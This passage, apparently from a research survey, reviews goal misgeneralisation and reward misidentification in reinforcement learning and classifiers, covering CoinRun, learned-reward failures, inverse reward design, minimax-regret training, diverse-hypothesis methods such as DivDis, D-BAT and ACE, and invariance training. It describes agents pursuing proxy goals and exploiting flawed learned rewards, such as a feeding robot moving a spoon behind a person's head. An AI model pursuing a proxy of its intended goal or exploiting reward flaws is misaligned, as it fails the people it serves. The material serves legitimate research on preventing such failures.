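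It is not always clear which failures count as goal misgeneralisation. Langosco and colleagues' formal definition requires a low reward and behaviour that is better explained by the pursuit of some goal than by a fixed rule for acting. In a simple grid, they calculated a probability of over 99.9% that an agent walking to the goal's old location was goal-directed, and 7% for an agent that wandered. But *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that they never define a low reward. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) reports a case of goal misgeneralisation in which the agent got stuck when the goal or some lava moved, but this looks more like a capability failure. The policy in that work was a readable decision tree, so its reliance on fixed positions was visible before any test, which makes this a useful way to find such faults early.

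### Predicting which feature an agent will follow

Most of these examples were designed to produce a failure, so we can learn little from them about how common such failures are or which proxy an agent will adopt. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied the choice of proxy more systematically. They trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a black ring in small mazes. Twelve agents learned one goal, and the other 96 learned two in sequence. They then tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including some with new colours and shapes.

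Each agent's choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young used some of an agent's choices to give each object a single score. With these scores, they could predict which object the agent would choose more often for about 90% of new pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of the result with the yellow gem. The two studies used different objects and training, so we can't safely assume that agents generally favour either feature.

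Agents also still valued features of their first goal after training on a second goal that lacked those features. When the two goals shared a feature, agents came to value it more and learned less about the second goal's new features. For example, an agent trained on a red cross and then a black cross would value crosses strongly but black only weakly. Reversing the order of training could change the result considerably. Brown and Young also built a small model that predicts an agent's choices from its training history. The model also worked for types of training it had not been fitted to.

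### A wrong policy or a wrong reward

In all the experiments described so far, the reward function was correct and the policy was at fault. CoinRun gives 10 points for the coin wherever it is, so training on the same reward with the coin in different places can correct the agent. A learned reward function may itself be wrong, and more training on it can then make the behaviour worse. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that both faults can occur together.

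In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied errors in learned rewards in three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a robot arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoon of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm. The researchers generated 52,326 comparisons between runs, using the true reward to decide which run was better, and fitted a reward function to these comparisons. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, and scored both policies under both rewards.

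| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Policy trained on | Score under learned reward | Score under true reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | Learned reward | 45.0 | −42.7 | 10% |
| | | True reward | 3.4 | −5.6 | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | Learned reward | 277.2 | −27.4 | 60% |
| | | True reward | 124.0 | 128.9 | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | Learned reward | 16.6 | −47.2 | 1% |
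| | | True reward | 10.3 | 248.4 | 97% |

The learned rewards predicted new comparisons well, but the policies trained on them performed poorly. The failure came from the rewards rather than the policy training, because each learned reward scored the bad policy higher than the good one. Tien and colleagues call this reward misidentification.

In Feeding, the learned reward used signed distance instead of absolute distance. Let d be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth, with negative values behind it. The true reward behaves like −|d|, which is highest at d = 0, but the learned reward behaves like −d, which keeps rising as d falls. Both expressions equal −10 when the spoon is 10 centimetres in front of the mouth, but when it is 10 centimetres behind, −|d| is still −10 and −d is +10. Nearly all the recorded runs approached from the front, where the two agree, so comparing runs could hardly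 distinguish them. The trained robot moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it.

The environment stayed the same in these tests, so re-optimisation alone took the robot to states that were rare in the recordings, where the learned reward was too high. The earlier experiments with re-optimised rewards also changed the environment, so their low scores could have come partly from the same overestimated reward in rare states.

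### Irrelevant features, noise and hidden food

Tien and colleagues then varied the inputs to the learned reward function. Reacher's true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the effort of the movement, but the learned reward also took joint angles and speeds as inputs. High speeds happened to be slightly more common in good runs, and the policy trained on this reward folded the arm and spun it. Performance improved steadily as they removed the irrelevant inputs. Removing inputs did not help in Feeding, because there the reward misused a relevant input, the spoon's position.

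Noise in the preferences also led to worse policies. In one test, simulated people sometimes preferred the worse run, at the rates the standard method assumes. In another, they skipped comparisons between two bad runs. In both tests, the learned reward was at least as accurate on new comparisons as one learned from perfect preferences, but the policies trained on it were far worse. Accuracy on recorded runs, the usual check, is therefore a poor guide to whether a reward is safe to optimise.

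The clearest result about state representation came from hiding the food in the Feeding task. A policy trained on the true reward still succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, since it could learn to move the spoon carefully. But when the reward function was learned without observing the food, success fell from 97% to 4%, and the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth and spilled the food. So learning a reward may require observations that a policy trained on the true reward can do without.

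Sometimes the reward function's inputs contained all the necessary information, but not in a convenient form. In Itch Scratching, more data and a larger network did not help. Performance improved greatly when Tien and colleagues added an input that directly indicated whether the robot had just scratched the spot. Penalising the policy for leaving the range of the recorded data made the results worse.

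### Choosing better comparisons from old recordings

The follow-up *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) looked at whether better-chosen comparisons could prevent the problem when all the runs have already been recorded. It used six small grid tasks with misleading features. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves. In recordings of agents that walk to the goal and stop, still water is a sign of success, but an agent can also get still water by stopping anywhere else. In another task, most keys are yellow in training but can be any colour in the test. At most a tenth of the recorded runs were bad, as might be true where failures are expensive.

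The IMPEC method keeps a distribution over possible reward functions. It picks the recorded run whose rank would most reduce the uncertainty, and asks a person to compare it with others until its place in an ordered list is clear. Each placement implies many further preferences. For example, if run A is better than B and B is better than C, the person doesn't have to compare A with C.

With the same number of questions, IMPEC scored 17.7 on a task with lava, against 8.7 for ordinary preference learning. It also had a higher average on the other tasks, except one where every method did badly. This evidence is only suggestive, because each method had just five runs. In a larger test with 25 runs per method, IMPEC failed twice and the ordinary method six times, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). With 1,500 comparisons, the ordinary method became about as consistent as IMPEC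 was with 300.

IMPEC can only choose among existing recordings. If no recorded agent ever stopped away from the goal, even the best-chosen comparison could not show that still water was irrelevant.

### Inverse reward design

Sometimes the recordings or training levels lack a feature altogether. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical designer, Alice, whose robot has to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests it on dirt and grass, and never thinks of lava. If her reward is a weighted sum of terrain features, lava gets a weight of 0, as if she had decided it was harmless.

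Inverse reward design treats Alice's reward as evidence about what she wants instead of as a definition of it. The assumption is that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment they have in mind. If w̃ stands for the weights she wrote and w for a candidate for the true ones, then

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w).

Here P(w) is the robot's prior belief about the true weights, and β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. φ̃ is the expected total of each feature when a robot follows her reward in the training environment. Z(w) sums the same exponential over all the rewards she could have written.

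Without lava in training, the lava entry in φ̃ is 0, so the lava weight drops out of w · φ̃. It also drops out of Z(w), because no reward would have led the robot over lava there. The robot's belief about the lava weight therefore stays at its prior, and the 0 Alice gave lava provides no information. Her weight for grass is informative because she could have noticed the robot walking on it.

The robot still has to choose a path. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, a four-step path crosses one lava cell, and a six-step path avoids it. The robot assigns equal probability to lava being worth −10, 0 or +10.

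| Value of lava | Four steps, across lava | Six steps, round it |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −14 | −6 |
| 0 | −4 | −6 |
| +10 | 6 | −6 |
| Average | −4 | −6 |
| Worst case | −14 | −6 |

A planner that uses the average reward crosses the lava, just like a robot that takes Alice's 0 literally, while a planner that uses the worst case goes round. So uncertainty about the reward is not enough to keep a planner off the lava. It also needs caution, or a prior that gives unfamiliar things a low expected reward. In this example, the planner that uses the average would go round if lava's expected reward were less than −2.

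Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a cautious planner using this method avoided lava on a grid, even when the designer had built no lava detector and the robot had to work from raw observations. They also ran a test with two sensors that had always agreed in training but disagreed on some new cells, which one classified as grass and the other as the target. A robot that took the reward literally went to those cells, while the cautious one went to a target that both sensors identified.

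The worst-case planner would also walk round harmless paving, and if lava were worth +10, its caution would lose it 12 points. Worst-case planning also helps little when no option is good under every candidate reward. If the coin and the corner are in different places and the agent can reach only one, either choice is worth 0 in the worst case. Shah and colleagues similarly argue that agents that wait until all their hypotheses agree can be too conservative to be useful. In such cases, someone has to give the agent more information about the goal.

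### Teaching a missing feature

A person may see a robot carrying a cup of coffee over a laptop and push its arm aside. If the robot's reward has no feature for distance from the laptop, the robot may wrongly infer, for example, that the person likes curved movements. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) let the person teach the missing feature before the robot learns what the person prefers.

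The person does this with "feature traces". They place the arm directly above the laptop, where the feature is strongest, and guide it away until the distance is comfortable. The method assumes that the feature only gets weaker along the trace, so in every pair of states, the earlier one is labeled as having the stronger feature. A trace of 20 states provides 190 such comparisons. A neural network learns the feature from a few traces, and the robot then learns from corrections or demonstrations how much weight to give it.

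On a physical seven-joint robot arm, features learned in this way were close to the correct ones. The resulting rewards generalised better than those learned directly from the raw state. The advantage was less clear when novices taught the features in a simulator. Bobu and colleagues note that some features, such as slowing down near objects, are harder to demonstrate well than distance.

Newer methods are meant to identify which features need teaching. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts from the observation that people keep a feature steady across demonstrations if they are controlling it, while features that the demonstrations leave open vary widely. The robot finds the features that vary, describes in words what it is unsure about and asks for demonstrations that address it. This recovered rewards better than random questions did, both in simulation and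 with people teaching a physical arm. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same signal to choose which comparisons to show a person, but assumes the robot already has a list of candidate features.

The signal would probably miss the problem in CoinRun. Every successful training run ends both at the coin and at the right-hand end, so neither feature varies and both would seem well specified. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) separates features more directly by having the person move an object while the robot's motion stays the same, so only the object can explain the change in what the person wants. Language can help too. In *Masked IRL* (2025), instructions indicate which parts of the state matter, and a language model uses the demonstration to clarify vague instructions such as "Stay away".

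### Asking a mentor in CoinRun

These methods rely on a person noticing a problem or on the robot knowing what to ask about. Armstrong and colleagues instead gave a CoinRun agent two hypotheses about the reward. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an agent could tell when it needed help. The agent had trained with the coin always on the right. In levels where the coin had been moved, the agent could hand over control for a step to a mentor, another agent that had trained on such levels.

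In one group of methods, the agent asked for help when it was unsure which action to take. All of these methods improved the score, but the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. In another group, the agent asked when an anomaly detector flagged the image, or the agent's internal representation of it, as unusual. These methods did better than the first group, but no better than asking at random moments. Random requests probably worked well because many came early, when the mentor could still guide the agent to the coin.

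To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two further systems on the test levels themselves to decide when to request help. The one that received the raw image requested help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one that received the agent's internal state requested help more often without the coin (13.4%) than with it (6.1%), usually near ledges. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. In training, an agent that ran to the right got the coin whether or not it could recognise one.

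This is a problem for any method that looks for surprise inside a trained agent. If the network has discarded the feature that marks the true goal, a change in that feature causes no surprise. However, the test used only one late layer's code, so an earlier layer could still have represented the coin.

### Training on the levels with the most regret

The simplest remedy is still to train on levels where the true and proxy goals differ, but such levels may be too rare to matter in ordinary training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) formalizes this problem. For example, suppose that the best possible score is 1 in every level and that the two goals differ in 1% of levels. A policy that pursues the proxy might score 0 in those levels and 1 in the rest, averaging 0.99. Training that stops anywhere within 0.02 of the best average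 may therefore stop at this policy.

Minimax-regret training optimizes for the worst levels instead of the average. Regret is the difference between the best possible score in a level and the policy's score. An adversary chooses the levels with the most regret, and the policy trains on those. In the example, the adversary would choose only the 1% of levels where the goals differ, and the proxy policy's regret there would be 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the best possible worst-case regret is also within ε of optimal on any mixture of the available levels.

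Tests of the idea used three grid worlds based on the mazes and on Keys and Chests. With ordinary training, agents pursued the proxy unless it differed from the true goal in about 10% of levels in two of the worlds, and about 1% in the third. In CoinRun the figure had been 2% or less, so the amount of variety needed differs between environments. With the cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods worked when the goals differed in 1% of levels. The most advanced method, which also edited levels to make new ones and had access to the exact best score for each, worked in all three worlds even when the goals differed in only 1 level in 100,000.

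In practice nobody knows the best possible score, so the method estimates it from the best score the agent has achieved so far. In Keys and Chests, good scores were hard to achieve by chance in levels with few chests, so the estimated regret was misleading, which made the level-editing method worse than ordinary training.

The adversary also needs access to levels where the goals differ. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if two goals fit the training levels equally well but differ greatly elsewhere, there is a capable agent that performs perfectly in training and pursues the wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that editing levels could prevent the failure even when the initial levels never separated the goals, but only if the edits could separate them, for example by moving the cheese. The method also assumes that the reward is correct in these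 unusual levels. That was easy to guarantee for cheese, but Alice's reward would be wrong for lava however often the adversary chose levels with lava.

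## Classification experiments: training several hypotheses when the data leave the goal open

A designer may have examples of a new situation but no rewards for them. For example, images from new CoinRun levels show coins in new places, but nobody has marked which images deserve a reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave this case to future work. Researchers have mostly studied it with classifiers, which learn from labels instead of rewards. These results are relevant to rewards because a classifier that labels situations as "success" or "failure" can serve as a reward function.

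### Cows on grass and camels on sand

In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) imagine training photos in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier can label every photo correctly by recognising either the animal or the background. The two rules give different answers for a cow in the desert, and more photos of the same kind would not show which rule the designer meant.

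This spurious correlation is complete because a feature the designer does not care about predicts the label in every training example. The usual remedies for an incomplete correlation give more weight to the exceptions, such as the few cows that stand on sand, but a complete correlation has no exceptions.

Neural networks tend to rely on the simpler feature. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, a 2026 paper, proves this for one simple model trained with the standard algorithm. Training several networks from different random starting points helps little, because they usually all rely on the same feature.

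### Three ways to make classifiers disagree

Diverse-hypothesis training tries to find both rules. It trains two or more classifiers that agree on the labelled photos and disagree on unlabelled photos from the new setting, and then someone chooses among them. The classifiers often share most of a network and differ only in their final layers, called heads. For two heads, the loss is

(error of both heads on labelled data) + λ · (penalty on unlabelled data),

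where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Three methods differ mainly in this penalty.

Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, makes the heads' answers statistically independent. Its penalty is their mutual information,

I = Σ p(a, b) · log [p(a, b) / (p₁(a) · p₂(b))], summed over all pairs of labels a and b.

Here p(a, b) is the share of new photos that the first head labels a and the second labels b, p₁(a) is the share that the first head labels a, and p₂(b) is the share that the second labels b. I is zero when one head's label doesn't help predict the other's. Lee and colleagues penalize I instead of rewarding opposite answers, because a head can always contradict another while using the same feature. A second, optional penalty stops a head from giving every new photo the same label, which would also make I zero.

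Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, do reward opposite answers. Their method, D-BAT, trains one classifier normally and then trains a second to disagree with it on every new photo. The penalty for each photo is

−log [p₁(cow) · p₂(camel) + p₁(camel) · p₂(cow)],

where the expression in brackets is the probability that the two classifiers disagree. If both give "cow" a probability of 0.9, the penalty is −log 0.18 ≈ 1.71. If the second lowers its probability to 0.1, the penalty falls to −log 0.82 ≈ 0.20. Pagliardini and colleagues prove, for two equally predictive yes-or-no features, that if the first classifier uses one feature, the second will use the other. The proof requires unlabelled data in which the features occur in new combinations.

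The third method is ACE, the "algorithm for concept extrapolation". Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, apply the penalty only to the photos where the heads are already closest to disagreeing:

1. For each new photo, multiply the first head's probability of "cow" by the second head's probability of "camel". A desert photo with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 scores 0.30, while an ordinary cow on grass with 0.99 and 0.01 scores about 0.01.
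2. Take the k photos with the highest scores, and train the first head to answer "cow" on them and the second to answer "camel".
3. Do the same with the labels swapped, and repeat as the heads change.

If K₁ and K₂ are the two sets of chosen photos, the penalty is

average over K₁ of [−log p₁(cow) − log p₂(camel)] + average over K₂ of [−log p₁(camel) − log p₂(cow)].

The heads are free to agree on all the other photos. Training them to give confident answers also moves the boundary between the classes into regions with few examples. Daniels and colleagues expect this to help if human concepts tend to have such gaps between them, as cows and camels do.

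### The mix rate

The mix rate is the fraction of new examples on which the two concepts give different labels. Suppose 100 new photos show 50 cows and 50 camels, and half the photos have grass and half have sand. A mix rate of 0.5 means 25 photos of each combination of animal and background. A mix rate of 0.1 means 45 cows on grass, 45 camels on sand, five cows on sand and five camels on grass.

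At a mix rate of 0.1, animal and background point to different labels in 10 of 100 photos, so an animal classifier and a background classifier agree on the other 90. DivDis penalises this correct pair because it trains the heads to give independent answers. D-BAT penalises the pair more because it requires disagreement on all 100 photos. ACE only needs a lower bound on the mix rate. With a bound of 0.1, it trains the heads to disagree on five photos in each direction, as the correct pair does.

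The table shows when the correct pair has the lowest possible loss in this example. Daniels and colleagues prove the general conditions.

| Method | Mix rate 0.1 | Mix rate 0.5 | Mix rate 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DivDis | No | Yes | No |
| D-BAT | No | No | Yes |
| ACE, lower bound 0.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ACE, lower bound 0.5 | No | Yes | Yes |

DivDis's best mix rate depends on how common each label is, and is 0.5 here because half the photos show cows. A "yes" does not guarantee that training will find the correct pair. Ordinary training would get a "yes" in every column, because it ignores the unlabelled photos and so never penalises the right answer on them.

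### Results with few or no new labels

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on two photo datasets that they had altered to make the correlations complete. In Waterbirds-CC, the training photos show waterbirds only on water and land birds only on land. In CelebA-CC, the training photos show only blond women and dark-haired men, and the task is to recognise hair colour. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination the classifier handles worst, such as waterbirds on land.

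DivDis with 4 labelled photos from the new setting did better than two fine-tuning methods with 128. It needs so few because it requests labels for the photos its heads disagree on most. However, part of its advantage comes from unlabelled photos, which the comparison methods did not use.

Training the hypotheses to disagree was essential. On Waterbirds-CC, DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two networks. Using labels to choose the better of two independently trained networks gave only 36.0%.

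In another test, each image joined a handwritten digit to a photo of a vehicle. In training, 0 always appeared beside a car and 1 beside a truck. On new combinations, methods designed for incomplete correlations did no better than guessing (50%), while DivDis exceeded 75%, and one label was enough to identify the better head. A heat map of one training image showed that one head relied on the digit and the other on the photo, so a person who knew that the photo mattered could choose the better head without any new labels.

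Pagliardini and colleagues also varied the source of the unlabelled images. The table shows the accuracy of the better of two D-BAT classifiers.

| Task | Ordinary training | D-BAT, unlabelled images like the test images | D-BAT, other unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit beside clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Digit beside vehicle | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Tumours at a new hospital | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |

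In the vehicle task, most of the benefit disappeared when the other images showed things like frogs and cats. In the tumour task, the other images came from a third hospital and still helped considerably. On photos of household objects in a new visual style, D-BAT barely changed the accuracy of an individual classifier.

Daniels and colleagues compared all three methods on six datasets with complete correlations, at mix rates of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The datasets were Waterbirds-CC, CelebA-CC, three simpler synthetic datasets and a language task in which every contradiction in the training data contained a negation word. They scored the heads on both concepts, such as bird and background. ACE with a bound of 0.1 did best at a mix rate of 0.1, and ACE with a bound of 0.5 did best at mix rates of 0.5 and above. DivDis had its own best results at a mix rate of 0.5 and D-BAT at 1, as the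 theory predicts. The researchers used test labels to match heads to concepts, so these scores measure whether the right hypotheses were among the heads.

A further experiment used the original Waterbirds dataset, in which some training photos break the correlation between bird type and background. ACE with a bound of 0.5 reached a worst-group accuracy of 70.9%, against 67.7% for DivDis and 51.1% for ordinary training. DivDis's score had a standard deviation of 8.1 points, so the difference between ACE and DivDis may be due to chance. ACE had a clearer advantage in recognising the background, with 90.7% accuracy against 72.9% for DivDis. With a bound of 0.1, ACE's worst-group accuracy was only 53.9%, so it depends on a good choice of bound.

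An engineer who does not know the mix rate can try several bounds. In theory, the loss on held-out data stays roughly level until the bound exceeds the true mix rate, and then it rises. The rise was a strong signal on synthetic images and a moderate one on realistic photos. Daniels and colleagues admit that they used the right answers to pick their cut-off for the rise.

In an early test related to AI oversight, ACE also beat simple baselines at detecting tampering with measurements, though a specialised method did better.

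### From two classifiers to two rewards in CoinRun

Armstrong and colleagues used ACE to learn a reward function, in what they believed was the first use of diverse hypotheses in reinforcement learning. Their agent trained on CoinRun levels with the coin at the right-hand end, where it received the true reward. The test then went as follows:

1. The agent explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, moving mainly right. It recorded the first 50 time steps of each and received no rewards.
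2. ACE compared these recordings with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training. It produced two reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.
3. A person saw an image that scored highly under each function and picked the one with the right goal. This choice provides one bit of information.
4. The agent trained for another 100,000 time steps in the new levels, using the chosen function as its reward.

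A "prudent" version skipped the human choice and maximised the average of the two functions. Each agent then played 50,000 new levels.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Script that only moves or jumps right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of two rewards | 65.42% |
| ACE, reward chosen by a person | 71.70% |

The script serves as a baseline for how often an agent gets the coin by accident. The standard agent beat the script by 3.63 points, perhaps only because it was better at avoiding monsters. The ACE agent, which had the chosen reward, beat the script by 16.20 points. In one level both agents jumped over the coin, but only the ACE agent went back for it.

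Averaging helps when an agent can pursue both goals. If it can reach only one of them, the average favours whichever is easier to reach, which may be the wrong one.

This experiment retrained the agent on a reward extended to new situations, a kind of test that most earlier work on correspondence maps lacked. But the evidence is limited. Armstrong and colleagues call ACE a "proprietary algorithm" and do not disclose how it works. Daniels and colleagues later published a method under the same name, but tested it on classification and did not repeat the CoinRun experiment.

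CoinRun is also a single environment, and the experiment did not include an agent trained on the true reward in the new levels. The ACE agent missed the coin in 28% of levels, and without that comparison it is unclear how many of these failures came from a faulty reward and how many from difficult obstacles. Unlike the ACE agent, the standard agent had no extra training in the new levels. Retraining an agent there on the "go right" reward would have shown how much of the ACE agent's gain came from practice.

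### Dependence on the data and the network

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, tested DivDis and D-BAT using the original code. Each method worked well only in a narrow range of mix rates, and accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points outside that range. Changing the penalty strength or the number of hypotheses did not recover the lost accuracy.

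The choice of network mattered too. Replacing the best combination of architecture and pretraining with the second best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points on Waterbirds-CC and the household objects. No network was best on both datasets, and accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image benchmark, did not reliably predict which network would work.

Which network performs best can depend on the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues kept the labelled images fixed and built two unlabelled sets. With one set, D-BAT scored 89.2% using a simple fully connected network and 56.7% using ResNet18, a common image network. With the other set, the simple network scored 55.4% and ResNet18 scored 77.0%. This happens because D-BAT trains its second classifier to disagree with the first, and the features the first one learns depend on the network.

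ACE partly addresses the objection about mix rates by replacing one ideal mix rate with a lower bound, but it does not address the objection about networks. Daniels and colleagues used one pretrained network for all their realistic images and another for text, so their results do not show how sensitive ACE is to the choice of network.

Training more hypotheses, which might raise the chance that at least one is right, did not clearly improve results on Waterbirds-CC. When Benoit and colleagues went from two hypotheses to five, D-BAT stayed at 57.1% and DivDis remained between 48% and 52%. With 64 hypotheses, DivDis got worse.

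They also prove that disagreement among hypotheses does not guarantee that any of them is accurate. Suppose there are two unlabelled photos, both of cows, and three hypotheses that answer "cow, camel", "camel, cow" and "camel, camel". No two hypotheses agree on more than half of the photos, yet none gets more than half right. The proof extends this to 2n − 1 hypotheses for n photos, out of the 2ⁿ sets of answers possible with two labels.

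In practice two hypotheses are often enough, because networks tend to learn features such as colours and shapes rather than arbitrary assignments of labels. The methods therefore depend on the same tendency that causes the original problem. They work when the intended concept is among the simplest after the unintended one, as the animal is after the background.

### Disagreeing for the wrong reason

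Heads can also disagree because of something irrelevant. If all the new photos came from a different camera, a second classifier could judge the old camera's photos by background and give the opposite of the background's answer for the new camera's photos. It would fit the labelled photos perfectly and disagree with a background classifier on every new one, without recognising any animals. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails when telling the two sets of photos apart is easier than learning another useful feature.

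Requiring less disagreement reduces the pressure to learn this shortcut, but ACE's heads can still learn to disagree based on an unrelated feature. Daniels and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for representing the old and new data differently. This could help with the two cameras, but it might also remove a difference that matters.

### Choosing among the hypotheses

All of these methods leave the choice of hypothesis to someone else. Armstrong and colleagues expect agents to eventually make the choice themselves, but both hypotheses fit every reward the agent has received, so it would need some other basis for choosing, such as knowledge of what people usually want.

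A reasonable defence of the methods is that they make the choice easier by finding which images to have labelled. An ordinary classifier may miss these images, because a network that has learned the background can be confident that a photo of a cow in the desert shows a camel. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) shows with a toy example that requesting labels where a model is uncertain fails for this reason. Two classifiers that rely on different features would disagree about the photo, which would flag it for labelling.

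The same idea works for preferences. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) keeps a set of possible reward functions and measures how evenly they split when ranking two clips. The score is 0 if they all rank the same clip higher and 1 if they split in half, and the method asks a person only about pairs that score above a threshold. The questions asked by Merker and colleagues' robot can also reveal whether a person is indifferent to a feature or has a preference they didn't demonstrate.

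Asking a person to choose between hypotheses helps only if the person can tell them apart. This was easy in CoinRun because each image clearly showed its goal. It would be harder if the two reward functions depended on features that look alike to a person. If neither hypothesis is right, choosing the better one still leaves the agent with a wrong reward.

### Larger and newer ensembles

DivDis and D-BAT need a separate set of unlabelled images, which is hard to define for a dataset as varied as ImageNet. In *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024) instead have the models disagree on training images that are hard for the ensemble to classify. On ImageNet-R, which contains artistic versions of familiar objects, averaging the predictions of five models gave 48.7% accuracy with their method, 46.3% with an ordinary ensemble,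 45.2% with D-BAT and 41.8% with DivDis.

The benefit came almost entirely from averaging. The best single model in the method's ensemble scored 45.3%, against 44.9% for the best in the ordinary ensemble, so the method improved the ensemble but did not find a much better single hypothesis. It also would not help if two features were perfectly correlated in the training data. If cows never appeared on sand, for example, even the hardest training images would not separate the animal from its background.

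*Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) attaches several classifiers to one feature extractor and trains them to focus on different features and examples. On nine real datasets, this often gave better worst-group accuracy than the previous best methods, without using group labels. *DIVERSE* (Eerlings, Zoomers and colleagues, 2026) adds small adjustable layers to a trained network and, without retraining it, searches for settings that keep its accuracy but change its individual answers. This could reveal that a classifier already in use is one of several that fit the data.

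Such ensembles can also detect unfamiliar inputs. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) trains heads to agree on clear satellite and aerial images and disagree on blurred ones, so that later disagreement warns of an unfamiliar input.

The thesis *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) presents a method that worked on the digit-and-vehicle images but not on harder tasks. Its other diversity penalties did not appear to help language models, even after many variations. Models trained only on difficult examples either reached the same solutions as a random ensemble or learned spurious correlations.

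### Invariance training

If a designer has labelled data from several environments, there may be no need to train several hypotheses. Invariance training looks for a single rule that works equally well in all of them. The best-known version is invariant risk minimisation (IRM), from 2019. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) use its practical form, which minimises

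Σ [Rᵉ(f) + λ · (∂Rᵉ(w·f)/∂w at w = 1)²], summed over the environments e.

Rᵉ(f) is the error of classifier f in environment e, and w multiplies the classifier's output, making its answers more or less confident. The second term is zero when the classifier's confidence is right for that environment.

Suppose the background matches the animal in 90% of photos from one region and 70% from another. A classifier that uses only the background should be 90% confident in the first region and 70% in the second. If it is 80% confident in both, it is underconfident in the first region and overconfident in the second, and is penalized in both. A classifier that uses the animal itself can avoid the penalty if it is equally reliable in both regions.

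Grunenwald and colleagues tested invariant risk minimization (IRM) on three text datasets, with three ways of creating a misleading correlation in each. For example, they inserted words that matched the label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. In the test data, those words always matched the wrong label. IRM was more accurate than ordinary training in all nine tests, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. When the correlation stayed as it was in training, IRM was 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate because it didn't use the correlation, which still helped predict the label.

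Another experiment used real biographies, in which gender predicted profession 99% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other. With this correlation reversed, average accuracy over ten pairs of professions was 78.8% with invariant risk minimization (IRM) and 43.4% with ordinary training.

Too strong a penalty can reduce accuracy when the misleading feature also carries meaning. In film reviews with inserted actors' names, a strong penalty made the classifier much less sensitive to the names but lowered its overall test accuracy from 73.9% to 70.4%. All these experiments trained only a final layer on top of a fixed language model, so they don't show how well IRM would work when the whole model is trained.

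Earlier results were mixed. Grunenwald and colleagues cite large benchmarks in which IRM had no consistent advantage. The results seem to depend on whether the strength of the misleading correlation varies between environments. When it was the same in both environments, IRM did no better than ordinary training. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves that without such variation, even unlimited data may not identify the stable features. It also predicts that a few varied environments can be more informative than many similar ones.

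Invariance training and diverse-hypothesis training need different data. IRM needs labelled examples from environments where the correlation varies, but no data from the new environment. If every cow in every region stands on grass, the animal and the background are equally stable predictors of the label, so IRM does not favour the animal. DivDis, D-BAT and ACE can learn from labelled data in which the correlation is complete, but they also need unlabelled examples that break it and someone to choose a hypothesis.

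## Audits of language-model reward models under changed inputs

Reward models for language models learn from ordinary preference data, which contain misleading correlations that nobody planned, whereas in most of the classification experiments researchers had built such correlations into the data. Auditors look for the effects of these unplanned correlations by changing the wording or style of a question and its answers without changing which answer is better, then checking whether the better answer still scores higher.

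### From pairs of answers to a score

A reward model usually starts out as a language model. Its developers replace the last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number r(x, y) for an answer y to a question x. They train it on pairs of answers to the same question, where a person or another model has picked the better one. The formula has the same form as the one for pairs of runs:

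P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / (exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)).

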